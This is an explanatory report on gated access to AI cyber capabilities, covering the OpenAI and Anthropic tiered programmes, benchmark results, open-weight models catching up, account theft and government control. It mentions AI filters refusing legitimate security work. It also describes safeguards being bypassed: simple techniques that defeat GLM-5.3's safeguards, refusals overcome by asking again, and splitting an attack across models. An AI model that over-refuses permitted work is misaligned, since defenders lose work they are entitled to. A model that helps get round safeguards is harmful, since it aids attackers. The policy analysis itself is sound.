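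Several independent detectors can reduce false alarms or make evasion harder, but doing both at once is difficult. Suppose the company in the example adds a second detector that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Attacks that get past, if attackers can fool each detector half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
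| Both detectors must flag the event | 1 | 9.8 | 75% |
| Either detector may flag the event | about 2,000 | nearly 10 | 25% |

Alerting only when both detectors flag an event nearly eliminates false alarms from ordinary events, but an attacker then has to evade only one detector. If either detector can trigger an alert, the attacker has to evade both, but analysts get twice as many false alarms as they would from a single detector. The company could send events flagged by one detector to an automatic check and those flagged by both straight to a person. However, real detectors' mistakes are usually related. For example, all of them may flag an unscheduled backup.

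Frequent updates make attackers' knowledge of a detector outdated, but they can also undo earlier protections. McFadden and colleagues found that updating a hardened detector to recognize new malware made it easier to fool again, unless they also trained it on altered versions of the new samples.

These advantages are smallest for a standard product used with its default settings. Attackers can buy the same product, test it in private and use what they learn against every customer who has not changed it. A small company with no security staff is likely to be one of those customers, and has nobody to check the alarms.

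## Can restricted access give defenders the larger share?

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can limit who uses it. Even if the company can't separate the model's ability to repair from its ability to attack, it can give trusted users access to the model and withhold it from everyone else for a time.

### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls this strategy differential access. It favors some users of a technology over others, unlike differential technological development, which favors certain technologies. In the earlier cost example, the aim is to lower *d* while keeping *a* close to 1.

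IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025, offers developers three approaches, which get stricter as a model's cyber abilities grow:

- To "promote access," a developer spreads lower-risk tools as widely as possible and encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- To "manage access," a developer controls who gets medium-risk tools and gives some defenders priority.
- To "deny by default," a developer gives high-risk tools only to selected defenders.

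For the message program, a tool that points out the missing length check might belong in the first group and one that writes a message to crash the program in the second. A tool that can take over any machine running the program would belong in the third. IAPS wants some defenders to have access even to tools in the third group, and suggests choosing those defenders by their role and by how well developed their security practices are.

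### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI began a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. A request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a maintainer or from an attacker who has copied the code, and restrictions aimed at attackers have also hindered maintainers (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI therefore checks who the user is as well as what they ask for.

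By May the program had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit to run against it, but it declined to try the exploit on a live web address and offered to check whether the user's own systems were exposed. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, wrote a program to attack the address and tested the program on the vulnerable server.

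The middle level lets a defender use a private copy to prove that a flaw is real. The work of attackers and defenders divides at roughly this point. Beyond it, the same action can be a legal test or a crime, depending on whether the machine's owner has agreed to it. A model can't determine the owner's consent from a web address, so OpenAI relies on verifying the user and on rules against testing systems without permission.

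OpenAI wrote that it had trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable. By late June, it had made the model both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, trained to be more cautious about a user's intent.

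### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program from one tier of access to three. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) presents the change as a way to give defenders abilities that are unavailable in the company's general models. Filters on the general models block most cyber work, though the filters still allow developers to review code and patch known problems. The table summarizes the tiers as described in Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

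| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
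| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals who want Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. For Red Team Access, a company must run background checks on its staff and supply evidence of its work. A testing firm can, for example, cite a recent CVE entry that credits it with a discovery. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage.

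Both companies also try to stop approved users from passing on their access. OpenAI bans resale and any use in products for customers. Anthropic lets security firms apply to use the models on behalf of clients, but the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

### Fifty tasks

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for a user outside the program. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same rate as with no safeguards.

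Anthropic separated kinds of work while keeping the model and its skills the same each time. Someone who misused a Defense Access account and openly asked for these tasks could have completed at most four, instead of 34. The filters offered no protection on these tasks in the Red Team tier, so safety there depends on choosing the right users and monitoring them.

Anthropic took the results as evidence that it could safely give more defenders access, which suggests that most of the tasks were attacks. If so, the test measured how often the Defense tier lets attacks through, but not how often it blocks requests that defenders are entitled to make. Both rates are needed to judge how well the tier separates attacks from defensive work, because a filter that blocked every request would have stopped all 50 tasks but been useless to defenders.

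The separation is also weaker than the figure of 46 suggests, because an attacker can use more than one model. Defense Access includes confirming that a vulnerability is real, a step attackers need too. An attacker could confirm a vulnerability with Claude and then ask a different model to write the exploit.

### Access to biological models and tools

Approval for cyber work doesn't unlock biology. Anthropic's safeguards for biological research stay on in all three tiers.

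The closest biological equivalent among the cases described so far is the IBBIS arrangement for the data and code from the DNA screening study. Experts there judge each request separately, whereas the AI companies approve a user once and then monitor the account. Reviewing each request suits a small collection that few people need to see, but it would be impractical for a model that answers thousands of questions a day. A company would probably have to approve that model's users in advance, as in the cyber programs.

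Reviewers would have more trouble deciding whom to approve in biology than in network security. A penetration tester can show written permission from a network's owner, but a virus has no owner who could give permission. A scientist who wants to predict how a virus might escape antibodies can offer only an affiliation, a record of past work and a stated purpose. Approval from a university's safety committee would help, but requiring it would exclude capable people who work outside universities.

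A temporary lead also helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can write and release many patches in five months. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 330 days to develop, so a five-month lead would have run out before the trials ended. Restrictions on the most hazardous biological tools would therefore have to last for years to help defenders as much as a few months can in software.

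### How long does a lead last?

A company can restrict only its own models, so defenders lose their lead once another developer publishes an open-weight model with similar abilities.

In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with older closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated break-in at a company with about 20 machines, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities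 similar to those of Opus 4.6.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, one run of the simulated break-in cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

UK AISI warned that its estimate didn't show how soon open-weight models would match the large jump Claude Mythos Preview made in April. In July, they still seemed some way from matching it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, on the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 failed to exploit any of them to run its own code, while the strongest models succeeded with 20 on average.

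Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Vetted security partners tested it during that time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then made the weights available for anyone to download.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report Anthropic's own tests of the model. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the main results:

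| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, had scored zero on the second test. One Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

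By these measures, Glasswing's partners had a lead of four to five months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* had predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. These measures reflect only one other company's model, but an attacker needs only one model that can be downloaded.

Restricted models kept part of their lead over open-weight models because they had improved too. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8 on CyberGym) but well behind on ExploitBench (54.4 percent against 78.0), according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks in October, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks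 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was still behind those of the leading models.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards entirely at about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but UK AISI found much the same with earlier open-weight models, and got past their occasional refusals by asking again.

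### What five months are worth

Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws on the day they get a restricted model, and fix half of those remaining every *T* months. If attackers get an equally good model after *L* months, the number of flaws still open is 1,000 × 2^(−*L*/*T*).

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Still open after 5 months | Still open after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31 | 1 |
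| 6 months | 561 | 315 |
| 36 months | 908 | 825 |

With five more months, the defenders in the middle row would have removed another 246 flaws, compared with only 30 for the fastest, who had nearly finished, and 83 for the slowest. A longer lead therefore helps organizations that repair at a moderate pace the most. For those that adopt patches late, speeding up repairs matters more than delaying attackers.

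The calculation assumes that the danger starts when the lead ends, but attackers may take longer to start using a new model. By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered this an argument against banning open-weight models. But the lack of a public link is weak evidence of safety, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Seven weeks later, the NCSC issued its warning about AI-assisted attacks, some of which used cheap open models.

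### Small teams and refused requests

Restricted access also keeps out honest people. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues against tiered access in *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new*, which notes that Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview to only about 50 organizations and later to about 200. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made the same complaint when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools and that a few companies shouldn't control them.

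Anthropic replies that it never meant to limit access to the first group and wants to extend this level of defense to as many people as it safely can. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, which largely answers the objection for people with the skills to use it. Neither Defense Access nor unrestricted access would help a small manufacturer with no security staff.

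New security firms have a harder time qualifying for Red Team Access. Without an accreditation or similar credentials, a testing firm must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Criminals rarely have such a record, but skilled testers who have just started a firm don't have one either.

Axios reports that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. If so, excluded defenders lose less than one would expect from the restrictions, but so do excluded attackers. Restricting a model helps only to the extent that the model can do things other available tools can't, and in 2026 that was truer of writing exploits than of finding flaws.

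A company's general models may refuse legitimate work even for people who have access to them. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into Anthropic's new restrictions in April while doing security work. Such filters have the same base-rate problem as intrusion detectors, so most of the people they stop may be honest. Approval reduces the problem, but both companies warn members that the filters may still block permitted work.

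Slow approval can also hurt defenders. If a new exploit appears within a day of a patch, a red team that waits more than two weeks for approval can't use the model to test its employer's defenses in time. Red teams therefore have good reason to apply before an emergency. Anthropic gives applicants Defense Access while they wait, if they qualify, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

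### Stolen accounts

Attackers who can't get approval may take over an approved user's account. Red Team accounts are particularly valuable because their filters block so little. If 1,000 organizations each have the full 75 users, and attackers take over one account in 10,000 each year, they would gain seven or eight of these accounts a year.

Both companies have tightened their login rules. Since June, OpenAI has required individual members with access to its most permissive models to use stronger account security. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins, which a fake website can't capture, for its upper two tiers and will extend this requirement to Defense Access on December 15. At least once every seven days, Defense Access members must also replace the keys that let their programs use the model, so a thief can't use a stolen key for long. Anthropic keeps records of members' activity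 by default to look for misuse.

These rules don't stop an approved employee from misusing the model, and misuse is hard to detect when the permitted work looks like an attack. The NCSC found that attackers already use commercial models through illegal resellers. As open-weight models improve, attackers should have less reason to risk stealing an account, because they could download a model that is nearly as good.

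### Who decides who is a defender?

In both programs, a private company decides who gets access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and risks, but also their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." That last criterion leaves room for judgment, which a company could use to favor its customers or keep out critics. OpenAI addresses part of this concern by telling customers that buying its services doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria and prefers evidence it can check in public registries. Published criteria make unfair decisions easier to spot, but they don't give rejected applicants anyone outside the company to appeal to.

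Governments can also decide which defenders get access. The R Street Institute reports that Anthropic paused its rollout after a federal decision barred foreign nationals from using its models. A hospital in Portugal may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, and attackers who break into the first can steal data about people anywhere. Leicht warns in *Cut Off* that people outside the small group of American developers need to prepare to lose access to the best models.

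*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that treating AI access as a matter of national security could remove it from ordinary debate and oversight. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts the need for security but wants to divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside groups.

Others want the government to do more. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call Glasswing and Trusted Access important but limited, and propose a federal program to expand them. Such a program could reach utilities and local governments that AI companies have no reason to seek out. It would also concentrate more power in one place, making Leicht's proposal to divide control more important. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense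 Through Differential Access* includes a smaller role for government: evaluating what AI systems can do. That would at least make it harder for a company to exaggerate a model's dangers to justify restricting it.

### Restricting findings as well as models

In December 2026 a dispute arose over whether to also restrict the results of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

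The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A finding is harder to contain than a model, which a company can keep on its own servers. A mathematical weakness may fit on a few pages, and somebody else can discover it independently.

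As in Rescorla's argument about software flaws, the case for secrecy depends on how likely other people are to make the same discovery and on how long the repair takes. Repairs in cryptography can take years because so many products share the same methods and have to change together. If replacing a weak method takes five years and a rival laboratory would find the weakness in one, secrecy protects users for only the first year, and it does them lasting good only if engineers use that year to start the replacement. Somebody has to tell the engineers that the method is weak, though they may not need to know exactly how to break it.

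This favors restricting the details over pausing the research. Cryptographers gain confidence in a new method by trying to break it, so a pause would slow the testing of replacements. A pause by two American companies also wouldn't stop Z.ai or anyone else from looking for weaknesses. The NSA's request makes more sense if the two companies are far ahead, since each new result then adds to what a spy or a careless employee could leak. But the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems, so it may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.
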